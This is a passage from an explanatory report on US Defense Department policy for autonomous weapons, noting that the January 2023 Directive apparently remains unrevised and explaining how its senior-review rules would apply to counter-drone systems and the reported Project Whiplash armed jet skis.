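The Department has published no update. Three months after the deadline, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new headquarters to run the military's drone efforts, with initial operations by 1 October 2027. The milestones in the article do not include a revised Directive. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes it as a reform of slow buying and fielding processes. Most supervised weapons of that kind already need no senior review, so the delays presumably arise in the ordinary approval process.

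The January 2023 version is still in force in December 2026, unless the Department has changed the text without releasing it. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, which it says could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 rules, jet skis that searched for enemy boats and attacked them without an operator choosing the targets would need approval from the senior officials twice. The same jet skis would need no senior review if they fired only at equipment, only to defend themselves or other uncrewed craft, and with an operator able to stop them.
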